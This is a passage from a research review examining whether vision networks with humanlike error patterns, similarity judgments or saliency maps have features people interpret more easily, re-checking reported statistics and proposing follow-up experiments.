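The 80% success rate may overstate how well people understand these units, because the two new photographs came from the extreme ends of the unit's range, where the difference should be easiest to see. The researchers repeated the test for ResNet-50 and a CLIP version of it, using less extreme new photographs and the same references. In the mildest version, the strongly activating photograph still activated the unit more than about 99% of images do.

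Even this small change lowered people's scores sharply with natural references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. Scores with natural references fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units people understood best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood best in the harder versions.

The test would be unfair if the less extreme photographs activate a unit for a different reason than the references do, which may be the case. In a sample of units, the researchers found that each unit's activations formed a single smooth peak with no separate cluster at the top, so they think a unit responds to both sets of photographs for the same reason. This is weak evidence, because a unit that responds to both dogs and cars could also have a single peak. Either way, people who had seen a unit's extremes could not say much about how it responds to more ordinary images,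 which a user would also need to know.

### A robust network with clearer synthetic images

One of the nine models was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, meaning it was trained on images with tiny changes chosen to make it fail, so that it learned to resist them. In an ordinary network, feature visualisation easily produces similar noisy patterns that strongly activate a unit but look like nothing to a person. Fewer such patterns strongly activate units in an adversarially trained network, so feature visualisation has to change the image in ways that people can see.

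People did substantially better with synthetic images from the robust ResNet-50 than with those from the ordinary one. The robust network also scored significantly higher than every other model tested with synthetic images except GoogLeNet, the network researchers had mostly tuned the technique for. The study didn't make synthetic images for vision transformers because no accepted method existed. Natural photographs still helped people far more, and with them the robust network scored about the same as the others.

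The robust network could be a small exception to the finding that humanlike models are no easier to understand, but whether it is humanlike depends on the measure. In the 2021 benchmark, networks with stronger adversarial training relied more on shape and less on texture, as people do. But they were worse at handling random distortions, and their accuracy dropped by 50% when the images were rotated by 90 degrees. In the re-analysis by Klein and colleagues, strongly robust versions of ResNet-50 seem to rank near the top on error consistency, well above the ordinary version. However, adversarial training directly removes the noisy patterns that spoil synthetic images, which would explain the improvement even if humanlike errors make no difference.

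### Choosing correctly without understanding the unit

The control experiment by Colin and colleagues showed that people can also do well in this task by elimination. It used two of the nine networks. When images from the middle of the unit's range replaced the strongest references, people scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the vision transformer ViT-B/32.

Colin and colleagues give an example in which the weakest images make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn. If one of the two new photographs shows corn, a participant can pick the other without knowing what the unit does detect.

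The 2023 scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting each model's score in the control experiment leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

But subtraction doesn't account for the fact that a model with a higher baseline has less room to rise above it. κ does, by dividing by the room that is left. The same division here gives (83 − 60) / (100 − 60), or about 0.58, for ResNet-50 and (80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6), or about 0.57, for ViT-B/32, so the two models are practically tied. The control experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust the original order, but only weak reason to believe the reverse.

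A later automated study has the same weakness, so it can't settle the matter. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that compares each new photograph with both sets of references. Its scores correlated at 0.98 with the human scores across the models in the 2023 study. Among 835 models scored this way, more accurate classifiers tended to have less understandable units, with a correlation of about −0.5. However, a photograph scores higher if it is unlike the weakest references, so the program can also choose correctly by elimination. Even an untrained ResNet-50, which can't yet recognise anything, scored well above chance. The study also didn't compare the scores with how humanlike the models' errors were.

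### How much of the null result survives

The 2023 study is still decent evidence against a large benefit. If humanlike errors made units much easier to understand, the more humanlike models should have stood out by more than a few points, unless their baselines were unusually low. The study is much weaker evidence against a modest benefit. The two known baselines differ by 6.4 points, more than twice the original gap between those models, and nobody has measured the other seven models' baselines. With only nine models, a rank correlation would also have to be about 0.7 to be statistically significant.

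The result also applies only to single units, and there was little reason to expect error patterns to reveal much about those. Error consistency depends only on a network's outputs. If someone rotates the axes of a hidden layer and adjusts the next layer to compensate, the outputs and κ stay the same. Yet the rotation experiment by Zhou, Bau and colleagues suggests that far fewer units would match a human concept. Humanlike errors might still accompany understandable features that are spread over many units. Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for such features and found a link with one kind of human alignment, but they measured that alignment with similarity judgments and did not test error patterns.

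The study also doesn't test whether humanlike errors make it easier for people to tell when a model will be wrong, which is their most obvious potential benefit. Participants predicted the activations of hidden units, not the labels a classifier would give. A test would have to show people images that a classifier gets right and images it gets wrong, ask them to predict its answers, and compare models with low and high κ at similar accuracy.

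## Vision models fitted to human similarity judgments

Similarity judgments describe a network's internal representations more directly than error patterns do. Colin et al. (2026) tested whether networks that agree more with these judgments also have features that people can understand more easily. One of their experiments, which tested the same network before and after training on human judgments, is the most direct evidence so far on whether humanlike models are easier to understand.

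The experiments use features from sparse autoencoders, while the study of nine classifiers used single units. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, give a reason to prefer such features. They tested 481 people on two older image networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. People were better at recognising the pattern shared by the images that most activated a feature, and at finding it in new images, than they were with single units. ResNet50 was also easier to understand than VGG16, but only when people judged features. Comparing single units can therefore hide a real difference between networks, which may have happened in the study of nine classifiers.

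### Clicking where a feature should appear

For each feature, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, showed participants a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, with a heatmap for each photograph marking where the feature responds. Participants used these as hints and clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. Because there was only one new photograph, they couldn't succeed by ruling out a second one, as people could in the older two-choice task.

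To choose the features, they took one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories and trained a simple classifier on each network's representation. For each photograph, they picked the three features that contributed most to the classifier's answer, which gave 1,677 trials per network.

The heatmap of the new photograph serves as the answer key. Let *p* be the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the clicked pixel's, and let *m* be the share whose value is no higher than the heatmap's average. The score is then:

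*s* = 0.5 × *p* / *m*, if *p* is below *m*

*s* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*), otherwise

Suppose a feature responds to the eyespots on a moth's wings, and 70% of pixels in the new heatmap are at or below the average heat. A click near an eyespot, on a pixel with *p* = 0.94, scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.90. A click on the tree bark, where *p* = 0.35, scores 0.5 × 0.35 / 0.70 = 0.25. A click on a pixel of average heat always scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance.

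The expected score for a random click is 0.75 − 0.5*m*, or 0.40 in this example, rather than exactly 0.5, because *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Features that respond only in a small spot tend to have a large *m*, so random clicks on them score lower. The formula therefore doesn't favour these features when people are guessing.

However, people may not guess at random. Someone who has no idea what a feature is could click on the main object, and features that help to classify a photograph probably often lie there. Part of any network's score may come from this shortcut. The instructions warned participants that a feature need not concern the main object, but the papers report no version of the task with uninformative hints, like the one Colin and colleagues used to expose the flaw in the two-choice task.

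### DINOv2 before and after training on human judgments

The before-and-after experiment used DINOv2, a network that learned from photographs without labels or captions. The human judgments came from NIGHTS, a dataset that Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DreamSim*. They used an image generator to make 20,000 triplets, each with a reference image and two variants, and people chose the variant that looked more like the reference. All three images usually show the same kind of thing, such as a moth, but differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects. Fu and colleagues call this "mid-level" similarity. Colin and colleagues count it as fine-grained, because people rarely have to compare different categories.

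*When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* (Sundaram, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train a network on these choices. The loss is zero only if the variant that people chose is closer to the reference than the other variant by at least 0.05. If the chosen variant is at distance 0.28 and the other at 0.30, the gap is 0.02 and the loss is 0.03. Training then adjusts the network's representations of the images to widen the gap. NIGHTS contains only triplets on which all the raters agreed, so the network isn't trained on cases where people disagree.

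Colin and colleagues compared the original DINOv2 with a version trained on NIGHTS and with DINOv3, a newer network not trained on NIGHTS. They recruited 162 people and analysed data from the 119 who passed their checks.

| Network | Agreement with NIGHTS choices | Median clicking score (out of 100) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 71.2 | 84% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.1 | 83.9% |
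| DINOv2 trained on NIGHTS | 95.5% | 86.8 | 77% |

People located the features of the NIGHTS-trained network significantly better than those of DINOv2 or DINOv3. The difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3 was not significant.

This is good evidence that training on human judgments can make features easier to locate. The two versions of DINOv2 share an architecture and their original training, so neither can explain the gap of almost 16 points. But the experiment covers only one network and one set of judgments. Participants also didn't name the features or predict the network's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would understand the network's decisions better.

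The improvement came with a loss of 7 percentage points in classification accuracy. Sundaram and colleagues had already found a similar trade-off in a wider set of networks, where training on NIGHTS improved object counting in 35 of 36 comparisons but made the networks worse at classifying natural images. Getting the clearer features may therefore mean accepting a less accurate classifier.

After training, the features also responded in smaller areas and depended less on the surrounding scene, and the synthetic images made from them looked poorer. Colin and colleagues suggest that the loss of context could explain the drop in accuracy, but they judged these changes only by eye.

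### Six networks compared

In the larger study, Colin and colleagues compared six vision transformers. Two supervised models, ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S, had learned to classify images from labels. The other four were foundation models, which learn from very large datasets and serve as a starting point for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP had learned to match images with text.

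Some participants did the clicking task. Others saw the same hints, described the feature in a short sentence, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. An image-and-text model scored how well each description matched the parts of the nine photographs where the feature responded most. A language model scored the similarity between people's descriptions of the same feature. High agreement suggests that a feature has an obvious meaning, though people can agree on a wrong one.

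The table gives the main results. Its last two columns come from *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a short conference paper by Colin, Oliver and Serre on the same six networks. Coarse-grained alignment is the share of odd-one-out choices in THINGS on which the network agrees with people, and fine-grained alignment is the same share for choices in NIGHTS. Guessing would give 33% on THINGS and 50% on NIGHTS.

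| Network | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence | Coarse-grained alignment | Fine-grained alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 47.5% | 85.2% |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 50.6% | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 41.9% | 86.8% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 43.3% | 87.8% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 50.7% | 83.5% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 40.8% | 85.1% |

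People understood ViT-B's features better than those of any of the foundation models, which are all about the same size as ViT-B. The smaller ViT-S scored about the same as DINOv3 and CLIP on the clicking task. When Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B stayed first, but ViT-S fell below DINOv3 and CLIP. The advantage of supervised networks is therefore clearer for ViT-B than for ViT-S.

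Colin and colleagues attribute the gap to how foundation models are trained. But the supervised networks learned from category labels that people wrote, and the test used features that help distinguish ImageNet's categories. Learning from labels could give a network features that match everyday words. The comparison can't separate this benefit from a drawback of foundation models in general.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood the networks' features. They were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them, scoring 15 points lower on the clicking task than they did with ViT-B. DINOv2 also came last on agreement and second to last on how well the descriptions matched the images. The differences in confidence were small, with ViT-B a close second at 3.61, so DINOv2 may not be especially misleading.

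The autoencoders may also have affected the ranking. An autoencoder doesn't rebuild a network's activations perfectly, and participants never see what it misses. The autoencoders captured about 71% of the variation in activations for the two supervised networks and 90% for SigLIP. Across the six networks, this share has a correlation of about −0.76 with the clicking score, meaning that networks whose autoencoders captured less tended to score higher. Some networks may therefore look clearer partly because their autoencoders left out what was hard to read. Colin and colleagues doubt that reconstruction quality explains the ranking, since it is almost identical for ViT-S and ViT-B, which differ by nearly 6 points on the clicking task.

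### Checking the correlation with coarse-grained alignment

The main evidence that humanlike networks have clearer features is a correlation of 0.84 between coarse-grained alignment and the clicking score. The longer paper calls this a Spearman (rank) correlation, but that can't be right, because with six networks and no ties, a Spearman correlation can be 0.83 or 0.89 but nothing in between.

The table makes it possible to check. An ordinary Pearson correlation, which also takes account of the size of the differences, gives 0.84 with a p-value of 0.036, exactly as reported. The rank correlation is lower:

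| Network | Rank, coarse-grained alignment | Rank, clicking score | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| DINOv2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DINOv3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| ViT-S | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| ViT-B | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| CLIP | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences add to 8, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × 35), or about 0.77. The usual approximation gives a p-value of about 0.07, and counting all 720 orderings of the six networks gives 0.10. Neither is significant at the 0.05 level.

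The result is also fragile. The conference paper rounds DINOv3's clicking score from 79.6 to 80, which lifts it above CLIP's 79.7. This alone lowers the rank correlation to 0.60. Scoring the clicks with the other heatmap method lowers the Pearson correlation to 0.77, with a p-value of about 0.07.

The paper's correlation between coarse-grained alignment and agreement between descriptions doesn't match the published scores either. The paper reports 0.85, but the scores in the table give about 0.58, which is far from significant. The paper also reports 0.85 for the correlation between coarse-grained alignment and how well the descriptions matched the images, and the table does give that value, again as a Pearson correlation. The first 0.85 may be a copying error.

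The data suggest a positive relation but don't establish one. With six networks, a single unusual one can change a Pearson correlation a lot. Colin and colleagues also ran about thirty such tests across different tasks and properties, so a p-value of 0.036 is weak evidence. The correlation with clicking was not significant on their second coarse-grained dataset.

The same caution applies to the properties that seemed not to matter. Fine-grained alignment correlated at −0.41 with the clicking score on NIGHTS and at 0.20 on the second dataset. The correlation for agreement with the image regions people attend to was 0.14. With six networks, a Pearson correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

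### Why fine-grained training might have helped

The two studies seem to conflict. Training on fine-grained judgments made DINOv2's features much easier to locate, but among the six networks, those with higher fine-grained alignment did not have clearer features. Part of the explanation may be that the six networks scored between 83.5% and 87.8% on NIGHTS, while the trained DINOv2 reached 95.5%. A comparison within such a narrow range reveals little about what happens far above it.

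Training on NIGHTS may also have changed something else that makes features clearer. Colin and colleagues did not report whether the training raised DINOv2's coarse-grained alignment. Fu and colleagues found that a similarity measure trained on NIGHTS relies heavily on foreground objects. If the trained DINOv2 does too, its features may lie more often on the main object, where people tend to click anyway. That would raise the score even if people understood the features no better.

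The most likely common cause is locality, or how far a feature's response is confined to a small part of the image. A feature that responds only to a moth's antennae gives people something specific to look for. One that responds to the moth, the leaf and the blurred background leaves them to guess what these have in common. In the six-network study, locality correlated at 0.99 with how well descriptions matched the images, even higher than the 0.91 for the clicking score. (These are also impossible as rank correlations, so they are probably Pearson correlations too.)

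Colin and colleagues measured locality with a formula that compares two ways of adding up a heatmap. For *n* pixels, it is:

locality = (√*n* − sum of values / √(sum of squared values)) / (√*n* − 1)

The locality formula measures how few pixels are hot, regardless of whether they are close together. In a four-pixel heatmap, locality is (2 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 1 if all the heat is in one pixel, and (2 − 4/2) / (2 − 1) = 0 if all four pixels are equally hot. If two are equally hot and the others are cold, it is about 0.59, whether the hot pixels are neighbours or in opposite corners. Colin and colleagues also tried a rough measure of grouping, based on how well the heatmaps compress as image files. Its correlation with the clicking score was in the expected direction but not significant.

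Locality could explain the results of both studies. NIGHTS training appears to have made DINOv2's features more local, and among the six networks, those with more local features were easier to understand. If so, human alignment might matter only because some ways of achieving it also make features local. DINOv3 partly fits this explanation, since its training encourages local features and it scored higher than DINOv2 in both studies. But the difference was not significant in the before-and-after experiment, and DINOv3 differs from DINOv2 in many other ways.

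An experiment could settle this by training three copies of DINOv2. The first would be trained on NIGHTS with the human choices shuffled, to test whether extra training on these images is enough. The second would be trained to make its features local, without any human judgments. The third would be trained on the real human choices, with a penalty that kept its features as spread out as before. If the second copy improved as much as the NIGHTS-trained DINOv2 and the third didn't improve, locality would be the cause. If the third also improved, human alignment would help independently of locality.

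As an easier first step, Colin and colleagues could use the data they already have. They could pick features of equal locality from the original and the trained DINOv2, then check whether people still located the trained network's features better. This would be less conclusive, because the matched features might differ in other ways.

Researchers could also vary coarse-grained alignment directly, possibly without using human judgments. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) reports that networks trained to sort images into only 2 to 64 broad classes matched THINGS similarity judgments better than all the other networks compared. Testing people on these networks' features would show whether features become clearer as coarse-grained alignment rises. Researchers would still need to measure locality, since the number of classes might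 affect that too.

### AligNet and judgments at several levels

Similarity judgments can also cover both broad and fine distinctions. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) present AligNet, a method for teaching networks both kinds. They argue that existing networks capture similarity between closely related things, such as breeds of dog, but often miss broader relations. For example, one standard network represented images of lizards as similar to images of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

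Human judgments are expensive to collect, so AligNet uses a teacher network to simulate more of them. Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted the teacher's representation to predict people's odd-one-out choices in THINGS and how divided people were. The adjusted teacher agreed with 61.7% of the choices, and the highest achievable score is about 66.7% because people disagree with one another. The researchers then used the teacher to group ImageNet photographs into broad clusters and formed new triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another.

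For every triplet, the teacher gives each pair a probability of being the most similar, and a student network learns to reproduce these probabilities. Suppose the teacher gives 0.90 to moth and butterfly, 0.06 to moth and lorry, and 0.04 to butterfly and lorry, while the student gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The loss is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.50) + 0.06 × ln(0.06/0.30) + 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.20), or about 0.37. It reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match. A penalty also keeps the student's weights close to their original values, so that the student keeps the finer distinctions it already makes.

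To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. This dataset, called Levels, is also the second dataset Colin and colleagues used. Some triplets contain images from broadly different categories, some contain images from a single category, and some test the boundaries between categories. On the broad triplets, the students' agreement with people rose from 36–57% before training to 66–69% afterwards. This is higher than the 62% agreement between one person and the majority of the others, which is possible because the students are also scored against the majority. Agreement on single-category triplets generally improved too, but less.

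These results also appear to conflict with the six-network comparison. Before AligNet training, a supervised ViT-B had the lowest agreement with human judgments on the broad triplets, at 36%, and DINOv2 had the highest, at 57%. Yet Colin and colleagues found ViT-B's features the easiest for people to locate and DINOv2's the hardest, while reporting a positive correlation between how easily people located a network's features and its agreement on the same kind of triplets. The two studies may have used different versions of ViT-B or read its representation in different ways. If so, a network's coarse-grained alignment depends on these choices, which could change its rank.

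AligNet also made the networks' uncertainty correspond more closely to how hard people found a triplet. For broad triplets, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 before training to about 0.5 afterwards. If this carried over to other tasks, users could more easily predict when a network is uncertain. But the result covers only odd-one-out choices, and no one asked people to predict the network's uncertainty.

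Training with AligNet generally improved classification in the tests that Muttenthaler and colleagues report. When networks had to learn each category from a single labelled image, the trained versions did better in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy on a set of photographs that networks often get wrong rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These tests differ from the one on which the NIGHTS-trained DINOv2 lost accuracy, so they don't show that AligNet would avoid that loss, but they suggest that fitting a network to human judgments doesn't always make it less useful.

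AligNet training also improved brain prediction for the nine networks in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. The average correlation between predicted and measured activity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex rose from 0.352 to 0.404, and accuracy on THINGS triplets rose from 48.0% to 57.9%.

However, training on similarity judgments doesn't always improve brain prediction. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) tested this training on models already built to predict people's brain activity. The models' agreement with the judgments more than doubled, but their brain predictions became 7% to 9% less accurate on average. A likely reason for the difference is that these models were already fitted to brain data, so training them for any new goal could worsen that fit.

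Muttenthaler and colleagues hope their method will lead to more interpretable AI, but they did not test whether people understand the trained networks better. No one else seems to have published such a test. Colin and colleagues note that work of this kind usually treats better prediction of human judgments as a sign of interpretability, without asking people to interpret anything.

Some indirect evidence suggests that AligNet would help. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* also broke down the representations of 162 networks into dimensions and asked people whether the top images for each dimension had anything in common. Raters found no common theme in 78% of the dimensions that were most specific to one network, but in only 4% of those that recurred most widely across networks. AligNet training made dimensions more like those of other networks in eight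 of the nine cases. Its dimensions may therefore be easier to understand, but the raters did not judge dimensions from the AligNet versions. Seeing a common theme is also easier than predicting where a feature will respond.

Automated interpretability scores can't yet replace tests with people. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that established measures of interpretability for a vision autoencoder's features did not correlate with one another or with a score that the researchers had checked in a user study.

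Muttenthaler and colleagues have released their trained networks, including a version of DINOv2. Researchers could run the clicking and naming tasks on that version, the original DINOv2, and the one trained on NIGHTS. This would show whether training on judgments that span several levels makes features clearer. Measuring locality in all three would show whether AligNet has the same side effect as NIGHTS.

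## Networks trained to look where people look

Training on similarity judgments changes a network's representation, and clearer explanations are at best a side effect. Researchers can also train the explanation directly, by collecting maps of the image regions people consider important and penalising a network when its saliency map differs from them. Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, call their version of this training the neural harmonizer. It makes the network's saliency maps look much more like the human maps. It is harder to tell whether people learn more from them, because the training directly rewards that resemblance.

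### Human maps from a game

The human data come from a game called ClickMe. A player sees a photograph and selects the parts that seem most important for recognising the object. Those parts appear on a blank canvas, and a partner tries to identify the object as quickly as possible. A pixel's importance is the probability that players clicked it. The game produced importance maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs. Players mostly chose the faces of animals and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

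The partner in ClickMe is a neural network, VGG16, so players may have learned to click on whatever that network recognises. In an older game, Clicktionary, both players are human, but its maps cover only 200 images. Fel and colleagues compared networks against both sets of maps and found the same pattern with each.

### Accuracy and human agreement in 84 networks

For the networks, they used the simplest kind of saliency map, the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels. It shows how much a very slight change to each pixel would change the output. They calculated the rank correlation between each network's map and the human map of the same image, then divided it by a ceiling of 0.66, the correlation between maps made from two halves of the players.

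DenseNet121 had the highest agreement with people of the 84 networks, at 38%, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext was the most accurate, at 85.8% on ImageNet, but its agreement was only 22%, the same as that of BagNet33, which had an accuracy of 63%.

Even 38% is not impressive. Important regions tend to lie near the middle of a photograph, so Fel and colleagues averaged the human maps into one fixed map and used it for every image. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched the human maps better than this fixed map did.

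The saliency method may cause some of the trade-off. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan compared the saliency maps of 195 ImageNet classifiers with boxes drawn around the objects. They also found accurate networks whose maps agreed poorly with the boxes. But plain gradients often gave blocky maps for vision transformers, which lowered these networks' scores. Overlap with the boxes ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, a method that computes importance from a late layer. ConvNext isn't a transformer, so blocky transformer maps can't explain its low score, but the exact percentages depend on the saliency method.

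### The harmonizer's loss

In simplified form, the harmonizer trains a network to minimise this sum:

loss = classification error + λ₁ × map mismatch + λ₂ × sum of squared weights

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong labels, and the last discourages large weights. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the other terms count. For photographs without a human map, training leaves out the mismatch term.

To calculate the mismatch, the harmonizer makes several copies of the human map and the network's map, each smaller and blurrier than the one before. It rescales every copy to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that only the pattern matters. It then sets below-average values to zero, which restricts the comparison to important regions. The mismatch is the sum of the distances between the two maps at each size.

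In a simple example, a photograph is a strip of four pixels and people consider only the first one important, which gives the map (4, 0, 0, 0). After rescaling and removing negative values, the map becomes (1.73, 0, 0, 0). One network highlights the second pixel and another the fourth. Averaging each pair of neighbouring pixels produces the smaller copy.

| Network's map | Mismatch at four pixels | Mismatch at two pixels | Total |
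|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4, 0, 0) | 2.45 | 0 | 2.45 |
| (0, 0, 0, 4) | 2.45 | 1.41 | 3.86 |

When the maps are compared at full size, both networks are equally wrong. Comparing smaller copies shows that the first network was nearly right, so training can reward a network for moving its map closer to the human one before the two overlap.

### What harmonizing changed

Fel and colleagues harmonized several standard networks. The vision transformer's agreement with people rose from 28.7% to 72.6%, and its ImageNet accuracy improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 also improved on both measures. EfficientNetB0 became much more humanlike but hardly more accurate. The trade-off between accuracy and agreement with people across the 84 networks is therefore not inevitable, at least for networks of this size.

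Some evidence suggests that harmonizing also changed more than the maps. In another experiment, 199 people saw images that showed between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels and hid the rest with scrambled noise. They had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each image showed an animal. Fel and colleagues gave networks the same task and compared how quickly accuracy rose as more pixels became visible. The harmonized vision transformer followed the human curve more closely than the ordinary one did, although its training had included no human decisions of this kind.

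### Why a trained map is weaker evidence

A harmonized network's saliency map is still its real gradient, so it can be a faithful explanation in the narrow sense that it correctly describes how the output responds to tiny changes in the pixels. But people usually want to draw a broader conclusion from it, such as that the network recognised the moth by its wings. Training the network on human maps makes its saliency map weaker evidence for that conclusion.

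An experiment by Bang and colleagues shows how informative an untrained map can be. They added a coloured square to images of handwritten digits. One network learned from images where the colour indicated the digit. It scored 99.6% on similar images but 46.1% when the colours were random. Another learned from images with random colours, so it had to use the digit. The most important pixel lay on the digit in 69.9% of images for the network that used the digit and 4.8% for the one that relied on the colour, so finding it there is about 15 times as likely if the network uses the digit.

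Suppose someone trains both networks until their maps highlight the digit. If the second network still relies on the colour, the ratio falls towards 1, and the map no longer helps users tell the networks apart. If the training also made it use the digit, the map is right, but users need other evidence to know that.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, prove that a gradient-based map can change while the network's decisions stay the same. A classifier typically gives each label a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax, a formula that depends only on the differences between scores. If "moth" scores 2 and "butterfly" scores 1, the probability of "moth" is *e*² / (*e*² + *e*¹), or 0.73. Scores of 7 and 6 give the same probability. So a network could add the same function of the image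 to both scores, whatever the function, without changing its answers. But the gradient of the "moth" score would then include the gradient of the added function, so the map could look completely different.

Using the gradient of the training loss instead closes this loophole but leaves a smaller one. A ripple with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 1,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change the slope by as much as 1. So a good match between the maps can't rule out that harmonized networks exploit either loophole, though that doesn't mean they do.

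### Different maps, similar decisions

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) radically changed the saliency maps of three image classifiers while reducing accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. A pixel-removal test on one of the classifiers indicated that it still relied on the same regions as before.

Training on human maps can also improve a network for reasons unrelated to what the maps show. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, studied networks that answer questions about images. The common answers in their benchmark differ between the training and test sets, so a network that has memorised typical answers does badly. Training one such network to match human importance maps raised its test accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%. Inverted maps, which marked the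 regions people consider unimportant, raised it to 48.0%, and random maps raised it to 48.1%.

The version trained on human maps and the versions trained on the wrong maps were right or wrong on the same questions about 90% of the time. Chance agreement at these accuracies is about 50%, so the error consistency is roughly 0.8. The human maps made the regions the network was most sensitive to somewhat more humanlike, but that had almost no effect on accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues think all three kinds of map helped by weakening the network's bias towards typical answers. A simple penalty that pushed every answer's score towards zero worked equally well, reaching 48.9% accuracy when applied to only 1% of the data.

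The harmonizer's improvement in accuracy may have a different cause, because ImageNet's test photographs resemble its training photographs, so relying less on common answers shouldn't help much. Penalising gradients could help in other ways, regardless of what the human maps contain. Training a copy on human maps shuffled between photographs would show how much of the improvement depends on the maps' content.

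Map training can also change what a network relies on. In the training images of *Waterbirds-100*, a set of composite images, waterbirds always appear over water and landbirds over land, so a network can learn to use either the bird or the background. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) describes training networks' maps to focus on the bird, using boxes for just 1% of the images. This improved their accuracy on waterbirds over land, where a network that relied on the background would fail. A changed map may therefore reflect a real change in the network, but only testing the network's behaviour can confirm this.

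### Hiding the highlighted pixels

One way to check is to hide parts of the image and see how the answer changes. In the invented example below, both harmonized networks produce maps that highlight the moth. The numbers are the probabilities the networks give to "moth".

| Network | Full photograph | Moth hidden | Background hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Harmonized, now relies on the moth | 90% | 15% | 88% |
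| Harmonized, only the map changed | 90% | 50% | 45% |

Hiding the moth hurts almost any moth classifier, so a large drop shows little about the training unless it is compared with the drop in the original network. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring the change in probabilities or accuracy, because raw scores have the loophole described above. The hidden areas should also be the same size, and what replaces them can affect the result, since a network may fail on an image with a grey patch just because it was not trained on such images.

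Srinivas and Fleuret ran a related test on small image classifiers, hiding the pixels with the lowest importance in each map. Accuracy fell least with maps from networks whose training had penalised large gradients or pushed gradients to follow the structure of the data. This training used no human maps, so if harmonized maps did well in such a test, researchers would still have to find out whether the human data were responsible.

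Researchers can check the test on networks whose reasoning they already know. *GridVQA-X* (2026) uses similar training to build one model that relies on the right parts of an image and another that uses planted shortcuts.

The experiment with partly hidden animals comes close to this test, and it suggests that the harmonized vision transformer really changed. But it doesn't show what the network uses within the visible regions. Bang and colleagues point out that a classifier could rely on an apple's pixels and still use only their colour. Such a classifier would pass the test but fail on a green apple.

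### When saliency maps help people predict a model

A saliency map may not help people even if it is faithful to the model. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) asked 1,150 people to learn how an image classifier behaves. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. Some also saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw maps during the tests, so people had to learn something that applied to new images.

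In the first of three tasks, a classifier told huskies from wolves largely by the background. In the second, another classifier sorted leaves from two plant families that differ in ways most people don't know. In the third, a standard network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows how often people predicted the answer correctly, averaged over the three tasks.

| Task | No map | Plain gradient map | Grad-CAM map |
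|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 65.6% | 82.5% |
| Leaves | 75.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| Foxes | 59.9% | 60.0% | 53.7% |

Grad-CAM helped significantly with the huskies and wolves, as did plain gradients, the kind the harmonizer trains, with the leaves. None of the six saliency methods helped with the foxes. Faithfulness scores based on removing pixels didn't predict which maps would be useful.

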